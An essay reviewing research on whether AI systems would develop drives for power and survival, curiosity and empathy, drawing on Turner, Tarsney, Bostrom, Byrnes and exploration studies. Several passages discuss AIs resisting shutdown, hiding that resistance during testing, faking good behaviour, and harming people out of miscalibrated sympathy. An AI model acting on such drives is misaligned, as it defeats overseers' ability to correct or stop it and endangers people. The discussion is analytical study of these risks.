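Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* what a perfect reinforcement learner would tend to do if nobody knew its reward function. In a very simple case, the agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two places where it can stay. It cares only about where it ends up, and each of the three outcomes has a different reward. Shutdown gets the highest reward in a third of the possible ways to assign those rewards, so the other two thirds favour entering the room. If the room had 99 places, 99% of the assignments would favour entering it.

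Their theorems extend this kind of counting to more complicated environments. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while a surviving player can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including many unrelated to the game's usual score. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that such agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense. Their proofs cover only optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, later work has extended the results to some agents that act less than optimally and to agents that learn their goals.

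Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a more general argument that doesn't assume reinforcement learning. He measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. An agent that survives can do nothing, which has roughly the same effect as being dead, or it can do something else. An agent with randomly chosen goals is therefore more likely to choose survival than death, and may give something up to survive. The same argument applies to free information, because the agent can always ignore it. Tarsney thinks the case for seeking resources is weaker, since it assumes that resources help with every goal.

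He also proves that no ranking of every possible situation by power can predict what such agents will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One machine lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets the agent choose one outcome to have a probability of 1/2 and gives the others 1/6 each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome can avoid it for certain with the first machine, but has a 1/6 chance of getting it with the second. An agent that likes only one outcome has a 1/3 chance of getting it with the first machine and a 1/2 chance with the second. The two agents would choose different machines, so neither machine is simply more powerful than the other.

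Tarsney concludes that the thesis predicts most when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, which would help it achieve almost any goal. The thesis may predict little about AIs that face rivals of similar strength, because seeking power is then risky and rules out other goals they might have.

Gallow also supposes that an agent's desires are random, but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He finds that rational choice favours leaving less to chance, keeping one's present desires and having more choices later, but not survival or resources in general. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the claim about keeping desires, arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow stresses the difference between having something and pursuing it. Being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one because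 he values the time it would take more than the wealth. Tarsney's basic comparison of survival with death leaves out what an agent would have to give up to survive.

### Why counting goals may mislead

Thorstad objects to inferring what an agent will do from the number of goals it might have had. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. By Turner and colleagues' counting argument, most agents would enter Dreamland if it were big enough. Engineers could then make an AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. But if a clever agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, we can infer little about what it wants from the number of states, which also weakens the original argument about shutdown.

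Thorstad adds that training doesn't instil values at random. A decent person who helps an old woman across the road isn't just lucky not to want to rob or murder her, even though there are far more ways to harm her than to help. He also notes that GPT-4o, asked to imagine itself as a superintelligence seeking a cure for cancer, refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. This shows that the model could recognise the right answer, but it is weaker evidence of how it would act, since Anthropic's cheating model also learned to fake good behaviour.

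Thorstad's criticism is strong against predictions about an AI whose goals nobody knows, and against the step from seeking some power to seeking enough to disempower humanity. It is weaker against the example of the 100 days, which involves no counting. Anyone who knows an AI's reward function can check the assumptions directly, and researchers can test whether the trained system resists shutdown. Byrnes's AI with a reward for its bank balance would meet those assumptions if it planned ahead and could influence its operators. Its balance can grow without limit, and its reward function includes nothing to weigh against the money.

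### Selection among copyable minds

Selection can produce a tendency to survive in minds that never reason about survival. Suppose one mind in 1,000 leaves 10% more copies each round than the others, perhaps because it is better at persuading people to keep it running. If its copies inherit this advantage, they make up about 93% of the population after 100 rounds. Nobody has to design the trait, and the minds that have it don't have to want to spread. Shkolnikov's control programs came to steer towards food in a similar way, without any information about how long they had left.

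Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, considers which human drives such competition might remove. He points out that human drives already serve reproduction poorly. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, but few men do, because people want sex and families more than descendants. Evolution has had little time to correct this, since human generations are long.

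Emulations could copy themselves almost instantly, and the copies would start as adults. Bostrom suggests that their population might double in days, much faster than any economy could grow, until the average income barely covered the cost of staying in operation. Emulations that only worked would then outcompete those that spent time on play, humour, love or art. The latter might die out or survive with a shrinking share of the world's wealth.

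Some apparently useless behaviour persists in nature because it advertises an animal's qualities, just as a peacock's tail shows that the bird is healthy enough to carry it. Bostrom doubts that this would preserve play among digital minds, which might not need to attract mates and could let an auditor inspect their abilities directly. Lenders already judge borrowers more by their bank statements than by their expensive watches. His argument is less convincing for play that teaches skills or friendship that makes partners reliable, because these could help a mind compete.

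Bostrom also imagines emulations handing over their arithmetic, their messages and eventually their personal decisions to specialised modules. If this proved more efficient than keeping a whole mind, humanlike minds might disappear, and their drives with them. He presents these scenarios as possibilities, not forecasts. Competition does not necessarily make minds selfish, since a mind that sacrifices itself for its copies may end up with more surviving copies.

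### Breeding or natural selection

At present, developers select models much as people have bred animals for tameness. A company can train several versions of a model, test them and keep the ones with the traits it wants. It can therefore select against a survival drive by discarding any version that resists shutdown. But it can select only for traits it can detect, so a version that hides its resistance during testing would still pass.

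The companies also compete. If customers prefer AIs that work without pause, a firm that breeds for playfulness will lose business to one that doesn't. Bostrom similarly argues that any local power that protects humanlike minds at the expense of productivity would still face selection through competition with other powers. If AIs could copy themselves and pay for their own computers, no company would be choosing which traits to breed for.

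He argues that engineers could not prevent harmful variants just by checking that every copy was exact, because minds would still change as they learned and acquired new abilities. He therefore prefers to change which minds succeed, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that keep human interests. He thinks this would last only if the world had a "singleton", a single decision-making power at the highest level, such as a world government or a moral code that everyone had to follow. He allows that humanlike minds might also survive a conflict by joining the winning alliance, if its members could make permanent commitments that others could verify.

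### Felt drives and drives held as means

Bostrom dislikes calling these tendencies "drives" because the word suggests an urge that willpower might resist. People fill out tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. A means also loses its appeal when it stops being useful. The agent that earns one unit a day would give up as many as 50 units to avoid shutdown on day 50 but nothing to stay on after day 100, whereas a person can fear death even with no plans left to complete.

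Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. An AI that valued its intelligence only as a means to its goal could similarly give it up once the goal no longer required it.

This difference affects how such minds would bargain. If the operators could guarantee that another machine would earn the remaining 50 units, the agent would have no reason to resist shutdown, but a mind that felt fear of death might still resist.

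Selection can favour a felt drive as easily as a calculated one, because a mind that wants to survive without knowing why may leave as many copies as one that has worked out the benefits. Brainlike learning could also turn a means into something closer to a drive through secondary reinforcement, the process that makes people value money for its own sake. A brain-inspired agent that had protected its power supply for 100 days to earn its daily unit might keep protecting it on day 101, even if it had nothing left to earn.

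## Is curiosity necessary, and can it be switched off?

Byrnes and Minai expect a general intelligence to need curiosity, and active inference includes it in the formula an agent uses to choose its actions. Machine learning researchers adopted it because a learner that waits for rewards may never come across one. Byrnes thinks an AI needs the drive mainly at the start and engineers could probably remove it later.

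### Learning when rewards are rare

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the agent did before a reward arrived. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, so it learns only if random actions sometimes earn a reward. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves through rooms, collecting keys and treasure and avoiding traps. Random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018).

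The usual remedy is to add a bonus for exploring:

r = e + i

Here e is the reward from the game and i is the bonus. In the simplest version, i depends on how often the agent has been in the same situation. If i = 1/√n, where n is the number of visits, the first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. This works in a small maze. But a robot with a camera hardly ever receives exactly the same image twice, so it would treat almost everything as new.

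Another method rewards prediction error. The agent predicts what will follow each action and gets a larger reward the further its prediction is from the truth, so it stops seeking out places it knows well. Random events are a problem for this method because they stay unpredictable. An agent in front of a television showing static can never predict the next picture, so it could collect rewards forever by watching. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem.

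Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991, and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues in 2007, proposed rewarding learning progress instead, meaning how much the agent's predictions improve. If the agent's error on the static is 10 before it watches and 10 afterwards, it earns nothing. If its error on how a stiff door moves falls from 10 to 7, it earns 3, and once it has mastered the door it earns no more. Such an agent prefers things it can learn but hasn't learned yet. However, measuring the improvement takes a lot of computation.

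*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced a way to measure novelty with less computation. A neural network with random, frozen settings turned each screen of the game into a list of numbers, and a second network learned to predict those numbers. Its predictions were poor for screens unlike the ones it had trained on, and its error served as the bonus. The numbers are arbitrary, but the same screen always produces the same ones, so the second network can in principle learn them all. A television could still distract this agent for a while, because every new picture of static is a screen it hasn't seen.

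### The results on Montezuma's Revenge

With this bonus, the agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human player and 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus. When Burda and colleagues instead rewarded errors in predicting the results of the agent's own actions, it averaged only 400, so this kind of curiosity was worse than none. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so at the boundary between two rooms the agent could never tell which room its next step would leave it in. It settled into moving back and forth between them because the unpredictability kept earning it rewards, as a noisy TV would.

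Agents that received only the novelty bonus, and no game points, still explored widely. One reached 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level. They also scored points incidentally, by collecting the keys needed to enter new rooms. Once agents trained on both rewards had collected all the points they could reliably get, they kept jumping over a moving skull and stepping between lasers. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stayed novel because they are hard to reach. A curious robot in a factory might learn to seek out near-accidents in the same way.

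Curiosity was not always enough. In another game, Pitfall!, none of the agents found any positive reward, although an average human scores 6,464. To finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on nearer doors, and the novelty bonus rarely led the agent to save them.

Curiosity isn't strictly necessary for learning the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The method in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* starts each practice run from a chosen point in a recording of a successful game. The agent then finds rewards often enough to learn from them, because the person who made the recording has already done the exploring.

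### Novelty in the brain

People respond to novelty even when it brings no reward. *Stimulus Novelty Energizes Actions in the Absence of Explicit Reward* reports that people acted faster and more accurately after seeing a new image than after a familiar one. *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans* describes activity in the striatum that tracked a "novelty bonus" in people's choices, much like i in the formula. This activity was stronger in people whose choices showed a larger bonus.

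Animal studies link curiosity to the zona incerta, which Wilt, Magnard and colleagues (2025) describe in *Zona incerta* as a small, long-overlooked structure beneath the thalamus. In mice, a pathway runs from the prefrontal cortex through the zona incerta to the midbrain. According to the review *Seeking motivation and reward*, activating this pathway increased thorough investigation and silencing it reduced it, but neither changed more cursory investigation.

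In a 2022 study by Ogasawara, Monosov and colleagues, monkeys could look at a familiar object to make a new one appear. Many neurons in the zona incerta became active when the monkeys expected something new, and inactivating the area made the monkeys seek novelty less. Many of the dopamine neurons usually associated with reward did not seem to control this behaviour, which fits poorly with the idea that the brain simply adds a novelty bonus to its other rewards.

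The zona incerta is involved in more than curiosity. *Neurocircuitry of Predatory Hunting* links some of its neurons to hunting and binge-like eating, and suggests that hunting may be one kind of investigation. *Zona incerta distributes a broad movement signal that modulates behavior* (Hormigo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) connects it with movement in general, so some of its effect on novelty-seeking could come from making animals more active.

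In both species, the zona incerta gets information about novelty from the cortex, which makes sense because whether something is new depends on what the animal has learned. This connection also suggests why curiosity should be easier to copy than compassion. An inborn circuit can respond to the strength of a surprise signal from the cortex without identifying what caused it, so the symbol grounding problem hardly arises.

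### One drive or several

The mouse results suggest that investigation has at least two levels, which are controlled in partly different ways. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne also distinguished perceptual curiosity, aroused by a strange sight or sound, from epistemic curiosity, the wish to know something.

People also dislike being confused. Someone who overhears half an argument may keep wondering what it was about, even if the other half is bound to be dull. Unlike novelty-seeking, which draws people towards surprises, the dislike of confusion makes people want to explain them. Byrnes is unsure whether humans have a general drive to reduce prediction error or whether other motives sometimes have that effect.

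An engineer would have to decide which kinds of curiosity to copy. An AI that only sought novelty might abandon a puzzle once it stopped producing new observations, while one that only disliked confusion might finish every puzzle it was given but never look for another.

### What an undirected learner might study

Even the best of these bonuses doesn't distinguish important subjects from trivial ones. Byrnes gives the example of Rule 110, a simple rule for turning one row of black and white cells into the next, which generates endlessly complicated patterns. A curious AI could run it in its head forever and ignore the physical world. Rewarding learning progress would not prevent this, because Rule 110, unlike static, always has more patterns to learn.

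Human infants seem to be born with some preferences about what to attend to. Newborns turn further to follow a simple drawing of a face than one with scrambled features. In 1991 John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed that a mechanism below the cortex draws newborns' attention to face-like patterns, and that the cortex then learns about faces from what they see. Newborns also prefer speech to many artificial sounds. Vouloumanos and colleagues found in 2010 that newborns listen just as readily to rhesus monkey calls, but by three months infants prefer speech. As with the gosling's detector for its mother, a crude inborn preference may be enough to guide learning if the right thing is usually nearby.

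A study by Poli and colleagues, presented in MindBlog's *Curiosity shapes brain-like architectures and functions* (2026), leaves open whether such a preference is needed. They tested how 275 infants explored, then built similar curiosity into artificial networks that chose among 20 cognitive tasks. Together with brain-like physical constraints, curiosity was enough to produce complex structures and abilities. But the researchers had picked the 20 tasks, so the networks could not spend their training on clouds or Rule 110.

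Language models don't need an inborn interest in people, because their training text consists largely of what people chose to write down. A robot that learned from its own cameras might need one. A built-in detector for faces and voices would make the robot interested in people, but wouldn't make it care about their welfare. Byrnes imagines an AI that cares about him but is also curious about how people behave when they are on fire, and so feels torn about rescuing him from a burning house.

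Two curious AIs would often have reason to cooperate, since one can share a discovery without losing it. They might still compete for time on a telescope, and each might want to learn how the other behaves when damaged. Curiosity also wouldn't give either of them a reason to report its findings honestly, as pride sometimes does for people.

### The case for switching it off

The burning house example is one reason to remove curiosity once an AI has learned enough to do without it. Byrnes argues that an AI needs curiosity at first because it knows too little to work out which facts will be useful. A knowledgeable AI that wanted to invent a better solar cell would look for surprising results even without curiosity, because it would have learned that they lead to better cells.

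Suppose a test takes two days and has a 30% chance of revealing a fault that would otherwise waste ten days. On average it saves three days, which is more than it takes, so an AI that cares only about the solar cell will run it. If the test took four days, that AI would skip it, but a curious one might run it anyway.

A commenter on the post *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* doubts that an AI needs a curiosity drive even at the start. It could learn from recorded data, many simulated worlds or the pooled experience of a large fleet. It might look curious to an observer but would not value information for its own sake. *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* similarly treats curiosity as a skill that training will produce if it helps to increase reward. These arguments are good when applied to systems with huge amounts of data, but weaker for a brain-inspired AI that had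 to learn from one body's experience, as a child does.

The argument for removing curiosity also has a gap. The solar cell AI could calculate the value of its test only because it had an estimate of 30%. In an unfamiliar place, an agent may not know what there is to find, let alone how likely it is to be useful. It would have to rely on having learned from experience that exploring tends to be useful.

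An AI might also stay curious, at least at first, after it stops being rewarded for discoveries. Years of those rewards could lead it to value discovery itself, through secondary reinforcement.

### How well language models explore

Language models partly test the claim that knowledgeable agents will seek information to achieve their goals. The models start with a great deal of knowledge, and most of their training includes no reward for novelty. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that the models explore mainly because they choose their words partly at random, and lists curiosity bonuses among several possible additions. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that a system that varies its actions isn't curious unless it also revises its predictions.

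Studies from April to July 2026 found that these agents explored poorly. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) put agents in simulated households and other small worlds, gave them no task, and counted how many of the important places, objects and possible actions they discovered. Agents trained only to complete tasks tended to repeat themselves and stop early. Adding a reward for discovery to the training made them explore more widely and do better at the tasks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a similar weakness in research agents, which committed to unpromising approaches so quickly that the experimenters set aside 48 hours for early exploration.

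In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) left complete solutions where agents would come across them. In everyday digital tasks, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b saw a notice offering the full solution in 97.5% of attempts but used it in only 0.5%. Some models may have learned that using a ready-made answer is cheating, but that probably isn't the whole explanation, because on computer terminal tasks, the instructions that did most to make agents investigate what they found also produced the best results when there was no planted solution. On the same tasks, giving the model more time to reason raised its use of the solutions from 11% to 37%, with no change in its training.

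### The rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a harder test, a collection of small games with no instructions or stated goal. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. A level's score is the square of the ratio of human actions to AI actions, so an AI that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 scores 1%. When the test launched in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the best frontier model scored 0.5%.

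OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in September with the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a setup that also preserved its earlier reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model was the same, so much of what looked like poor exploration was probably poor memory of what it had already tried. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with a setup that also preserved its earlier reasoning.

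Other systems explored well because their designers gave them a procedure. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program and test it against what happened. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13% to 95% on the easier public games without retraining. *OPINE-World* (2026) reports that removing one agent's exploration component cut its score from 78 to 58. In a shorter comparison, replacing that component with occasional random exploration was worse than removing it. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard with agents that tested hypotheses but had no learned exploration policy.

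These results support Byrnes's claim that a capable agent can seek information without an inborn wish for it. They don't show that the leading models lack such a wish. Marcus (2026) complained in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, on the day of the model's release, that outsiders knew little about how it worked. Its training might have included a reward for novelty, practice on similar games, or only rewards for finishing other tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers could raise scores by training on many lookalike games. The scoring also penalises wasted actions, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, so an agent that loved novelty for its own sake would have to restrain itself to do well.

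### An experiment on removal

To test whether curiosity can be removed, researchers would need a learner that starts from nothing, because a language model already benefits from human curiosity. They could train many copies in varied simulated worlds, rewarding all of them for completing tasks and some for discovering new things as well. One group would keep the discovery bonus throughout, others would lose it early or late, and one would never have it. Burda and colleagues' agent already estimated its future game reward and its future bonus separately, which would make the bonus easy to remove. After removing it, researchers would continue training on task rewards alone long enough for leftover habits to fade.

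Afterwards, every agent would enter unfamiliar worlds containing hidden objects, only some of them useful. If Byrnes is right, the agents that lost the bonus early would do badly, while those that lost it late would complete as many tasks as the agents that kept it but spend less time on useless objects. If the agents that lost it late completed fewer tasks, even a capable agent would still need curiosity for its own sake. If the agents that never had the bonus did just as well, curiosity would not be necessary even at the start. The training worlds would have to be varied enough for a fair test, since an agent that had rarely gained by searching would have no reason to expect hidden objects in a new world.

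## Can empathy be copied, and whom would it cover?

Empathy includes at least three abilities: understanding what someone else is feeling, catching the feeling, and caring about the person. A doctor may understand a patient's fear without becoming afraid, and a swindler may understand a victim's fear and exploit it. A brain-inspired AI might learn to understand feelings through curiosity alone, because people are part of the world it would learn to predict. But Byrnes expects builders to leave out caring, along with other social instincts.

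### Understanding without caring

Psychopathy is a set of traits that includes callousness, manipulativeness and shallow emotions. For *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits*, Utanğaç and Lander (2026) showed 227 adults in Britain 40 photographs of people in emotional situations. For each photograph, participants chose which of four words matched the emotion, then rated how much they empathised with the person. Those with stronger psychopathic traits gave lower ratings but named the emotions about as well as everyone else. But on a questionnaire they described themselves as worse at understanding others, so studies that rely on self-description can mislead.

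Other research supports this. *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates' Cognitive Empathy* finds a correlation of only 0.09 between prisoners' psychopathy scores and their skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. *Cold hearts and dark minds* combines 11 studies of affective empathy, the tendency to share other people's feelings, and finds a correlation of −0.35 with psychopathy. This means that differences in one trait account for about 12% of the variation in the other.

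In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) scanned the brains of 121 male prisoners as they looked at pictures of painful accidents, such as a finger caught in a door. When the 37 men with the highest psychopathy scores imagined the accident happening to themselves, they had a strong response in the anterior insula, a region involved in the unpleasantness of pain. When they imagined it happening to someone else, that response was weaker than in low-scoring prisoners, and activity was higher in their ventral striatum, which helps the brain anticipate rewards. Decety and colleagues suggest that these men may enjoy other people's pain, but the ventral striatum responds to many things, so the scans can't show whether they do.

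The weak response to others' pain may reflect a habit more than an inability. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes an experiment by Meffert and colleagues in which adults with psychopathy watched clips of a hand being hurt. Their brain activity overlapped little with their response to the same pain in their own hands. When the researchers asked them to imagine what the person felt, the overlap became similar to other people's. Decety's prisoners also had instructions, but only to imagine the accident happening to someone else, which they could do without dwelling on how it felt.

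Not every study finds a difference. *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types* combines eight studies and finds almost no correlation (−0.01) between total psychopathy scores and emotional responsiveness. Many total scores mix callousness with impulsive and antisocial behaviour, which could hide a link between callousness and responsiveness. So the evidence that psychopathic people can understand feelings is stronger than the evidence about which feelings they lack.

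### What distinguishes extraordinary altruists

Caring doesn't seem to come from catching other people's distress, because the most altruistic people would then be easily upset. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns* (Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues, 2023) compared 207 ordinary adults with 347 people who had made a rare and serious sacrifice for others, such as donating a kidney or risking their lives in a rescue. Four of the six groups of altruists reported less personal distress in emergencies than the ordinary adults did.

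The altruists also placed more value on the welfare of people they weren't close to. Participants imagined a list of the 100 people closest to them and chose how much money they would give up for people at different places on it. The usual formula for such choices is

v = V / (1 + kN)

Here N is the person's place on the list, v is the amount given up for that person, V is the amount before any reduction for distance, and k determines how quickly generosity declines. If V is $70 and k is 0.06, the amount given up for the hundredth person is $10. If k is a quarter of that, the amount rises to $28. In people who had donated a kidney to a stranger, k was roughly a quarter of its value in ordinary adults.

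Altruists may still share other people's feelings more fully. In *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress* (O'Connell, Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues, 2019), 29 such donors and 28 other adults watched a stranger receive painful pressure on a thumbnail, and later received the same pain themselves. Both groups rated the stranger's pain about equally, but in parts of the donors' brains, including the anterior insula, the response to the stranger's pain looked more like the response to their own. When the researchers asked everyone to imagine the stranger's feelings, this difference disappeared for pain, but the donors still shared more of the stranger's fear before the pain.

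Donors can apparently share a stranger's pain without being overwhelmed by it. *Empathic concern drives costly altruism* likewise finds that concern for others predicts costly helping better than a tendency to become distressed does. As in Meffert's experiment, much of the difference between people is in what they do without being asked. An AI that considered people's feelings only on request would do little to protect anyone its instructions didn't mention.

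People can also care strongly about others without having stronger moral feelings in general. Amormino, Ploe and Marsh (2022), in *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists*, found that 61 kidney donors were more concerned about harm than 58 other adults, but no more concerned about other moral matters. This gives some hope that engineers could copy compassion without copying every other social instinct.

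### Byrnes's circuit for caring

Byrnes proposes a mechanism in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). Suppose Leo walks into Hana's office looking worried. Circuits in her brainstem respond to crude signs of a human being, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking, and switch on a signal in her Steering Subsystem. Byrnes calls this signal the "thinking of a conspecific" flag, where a conspecific is a member of one's own species.

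These detectors work only when Hana can see or hear Leo. But one of her Thought Assessors, which are trainable prediction circuits, has learned over the years which thoughts tend to accompany the flag. It can also switch the flag on when she reads an email from Leo or remembers him.

Next, the flag redirects her attention. Hana's cortex contains a model of bodily feelings, which it normally matches to signals from her own body. Byrnes suggests that when the flag comes on, the cortex ignores those signals for a fraction of a second. Because Hana is paying attention to Leo, the model settles on the feeling that best fits him, worry.

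A second Thought Assessor turns this into a signal that the Steering Subsystem can use. It has learned from Hana's own experience which patterns in her cortex go with displeasure, and it now responds to the pattern for worry even though the worry is Leo's. The Steering Subsystem has no concept of Leo or his problems, but a displeasure signal that arrives while the flag is on can stand for someone else's displeasure.

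This second assessor must stop learning while Hana's attention is away from her own body. Otherwise, whenever other people's feelings didn't match hers, its responses to them would be corrected as errors. It would gradually stop responding to other people's feelings, and Hana's empathy would fade as her brain got better at telling people apart.

### Compassion, spite and the four rewards

Hana's reaction then depends on a setting that runs from friend to enemy. If Leo counts as a friend, his displeasure is unpleasant for her and she wants to relieve it, but if he counts as an enemy, she finds it rewarding. The strength of her reaction depends on her arousal, or how alert the encounter makes her. She may like her boss and her neighbour equally but react more to her boss's moods, because more is at stake.

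A simplified version of the rule is

r = a × f × p

Here r is Hana's reward, a is her arousal, f is the friend–enemy setting and p is the pleasure the other person seems to feel. If Leo seems displeased (p = −6) and Hana's arousal is 0.5, her reward is −3 when f is +1 and +3 when f is −1.

Byrnes doesn't know everything that determines f. He suggests that we gradually come to see people as friends if good things happen around them, as when someone brings us food when we're hungry. An AI with this rule might come to see whoever helped it finish its work as a friend and a cautious supervisor as an enemy.

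He argues that the same circuit produces the wish to be liked. Eye contact triggers it strongly, and people who make eye contact are usually thinking about the person they are looking at. Hana's circuit therefore often responds to Leo's feelings when they are about her, so she learns to want him to feel good about her in particular. *Social drives 1* (2025) divides the circuit's rewards into four types, by the friend–enemy setting and by whether the other person is thinking about oneself.

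| Setting | Other person is thinking about something else | Other person is thinking about oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: wanting a friend to be happy | Approval Reward: wanting a friend's good opinion |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: wanting an enemy to suffer | Provocation Reward: wanting to pick a fight |

Byrnes connects Approval Reward with pride, the pursuit of status and respect for social norms. He would leave the two enemy rewards out of an AI.

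### What is established

Byrnes is confident about the inborn detectors and the assessors that extend them, and fairly confident about the shifts in attention. He calls his specific examples of social instincts more speculative and "oversimplified at best". Evidence from animals supports the claim about inborn detectors. Almost all animals treat members of their own species differently from everything else, for instance when mating or raising young, so they must have some inborn way to recognise them. Nobody has found the flag that signals this recognition, but Byrnes guesses that it is in one of the small cell groups of the medial preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus.

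The similar brain patterns that O'Connell and colleagues found fit the idea that people read others' feelings with circuits trained on their own feelings. They don't show that the brain briefly disregards its own body, and the scanner was too slow to detect a change lasting a fraction of a second. Meffert's results would also make sense if the flag came on only weakly in psychopathy, since deliberate effort could then make up for it. But *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* suggests another explanation, that psychopathic people might pay less attention to emotional events.

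Evidence from rats is similarly ambiguous. In 2014, Bartal and colleagues found that rats released trapped companions, but only those they felt friendly towards. Byrnes thinks his circuit could explain this, but so could something simpler, such as an inborn reward for hearing another rat's happy squeak. The spiteful half of the circuit would lead rats to go out of their way to harm rats they hate, but he found no evidence on whether they do.

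### Who would count as one of us

For people, "human" and "member of my own species" refer to the same group. An engineer who copied the circuit into an AI would have to choose between them or find some other rule. Byrnes is inclined to tune the detectors to people alone, leaving out even animals. He expects the AI to treat animals well because most people want that.

An AI built this way might care about people but not about other digital minds. If two such AIs needed the same power supply, neither would care that the other might shut down. Learning could extend their empathy to digital minds, since people come to care about friends they know only through letters. But an AI with no face or voice would have to resemble a person in some other way, perhaps by writing like one. If digital minds can suffer, a detector that responds only to humans could produce a large population of them that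 are indifferent to one another's suffering.

A loose detector would cause different problems. An AI might spend money on the comfort of teddy bears. Such an AI would also be easy to exploit, since another AI could get the larger share of the power by displaying a distressed face, whether or not it felt anything. *Social drives 1* notes that people already manipulate sympathetic friends with exaggerated feelings, and a program could do the same with far less effort.

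Without any detector, the AI would never turn its attention from its own state to someone else's. It could still learn to recognise grief and predict what a grieving person would do, but those predictions would not affect its rewards.

Even a good detector wouldn't guarantee that sympathy reached everyone it should. People can fail to sympathise because they aren't paying attention, because they see someone as an object, an enemy or unimportant, or because they wrongly believe the person is fine. Sympathy Reward encourages these failures because another person's suffering is unpleasant to think about, so looking away brings relief. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend than that they look away. He suggests that love, anxiety and the wish to be seen as compassionate keep them looking. An AI with Sympathy Reward but not those other motives might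 learn to avoid seeing suffering, for example by switching off the camera in a hospital ward.

A partial copy could also misread feelings that the AI had never had. Hana's second assessor can recognise Leo's displeasure because it has learned from her own. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* warns that leaving out any major human emotion could disrupt this kind of recognition. This complicates Benitez, Pennartz and Senn's suggestion that machines could be spared the unpleasant side of pain and still have empathy. If Byrnes is right about the circuit, such a machine would need some other way to learn what pain means to the people who feel it.

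### Why sympathy alone could be dangerous

Sympathy Reward depends on how people seem to feel and ignores what they have chosen. Byrnes argues that a powerful AI with only this drive might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips, much as Herd and colleagues feared from an AI with the fixed goal of making people happy. Sympathy would give it one reason to hesitate, because people would be terrified while it tied them down. But an AI that added up feelings over time could still go ahead, because fifty years of bliss would outweigh an hour of terror.

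The circuit can respond to people's feelings, but not easily to their wishes. The Steering Subsystem has its own signal for displeasure, so an assessor can learn which thoughts accompany that signal. The subsystem has no signal for wanting to become a violinist or to be left alone. Byrnes therefore expects social instincts to respond directly only to what other people seem to feel. To make an AI respect a choice that will probably make someone unhappy, engineers would need something beyond this circuit.

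People feel a milder version of the same temptation. Byrnes gives the example of slipping a magical antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, and he thinks sympathy also helped motivate lobotomies. Approval Reward usually holds people back, because they take pride in respecting others' preferences. He hopes an AI with both rewards would show similar restraint.

A very weak Sympathy Reward would have no effect and a very strong one would overwhelm everything else, so Byrnes reasons that some range in between should be safe and useful. He concedes that nobody knows where that range is. It might also change as the AI becomes more powerful, because a strength that leads an AI with few powers to give thoughtful gifts could lead it to do something much worse once it can alter brains.

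Sympathy could also set AIs against each other. Two AIs that each felt strongly for their own patient might fight over the last hospital bed, and a third that sympathised equally with both patients would be better placed to decide.

### Other ways to build empathy

*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* suggests, more hopefully, that simulating other people, which everyone does in social situations, brings a weak wish to satisfy their preferences. An AI that became better at simulating people might then become kinder without any special circuit. Psychopathy counts against this, because psychopathic people can often simulate other people's feelings well when asked. Byrnes would add that a learner soon drops any wish that its rewards don't support.

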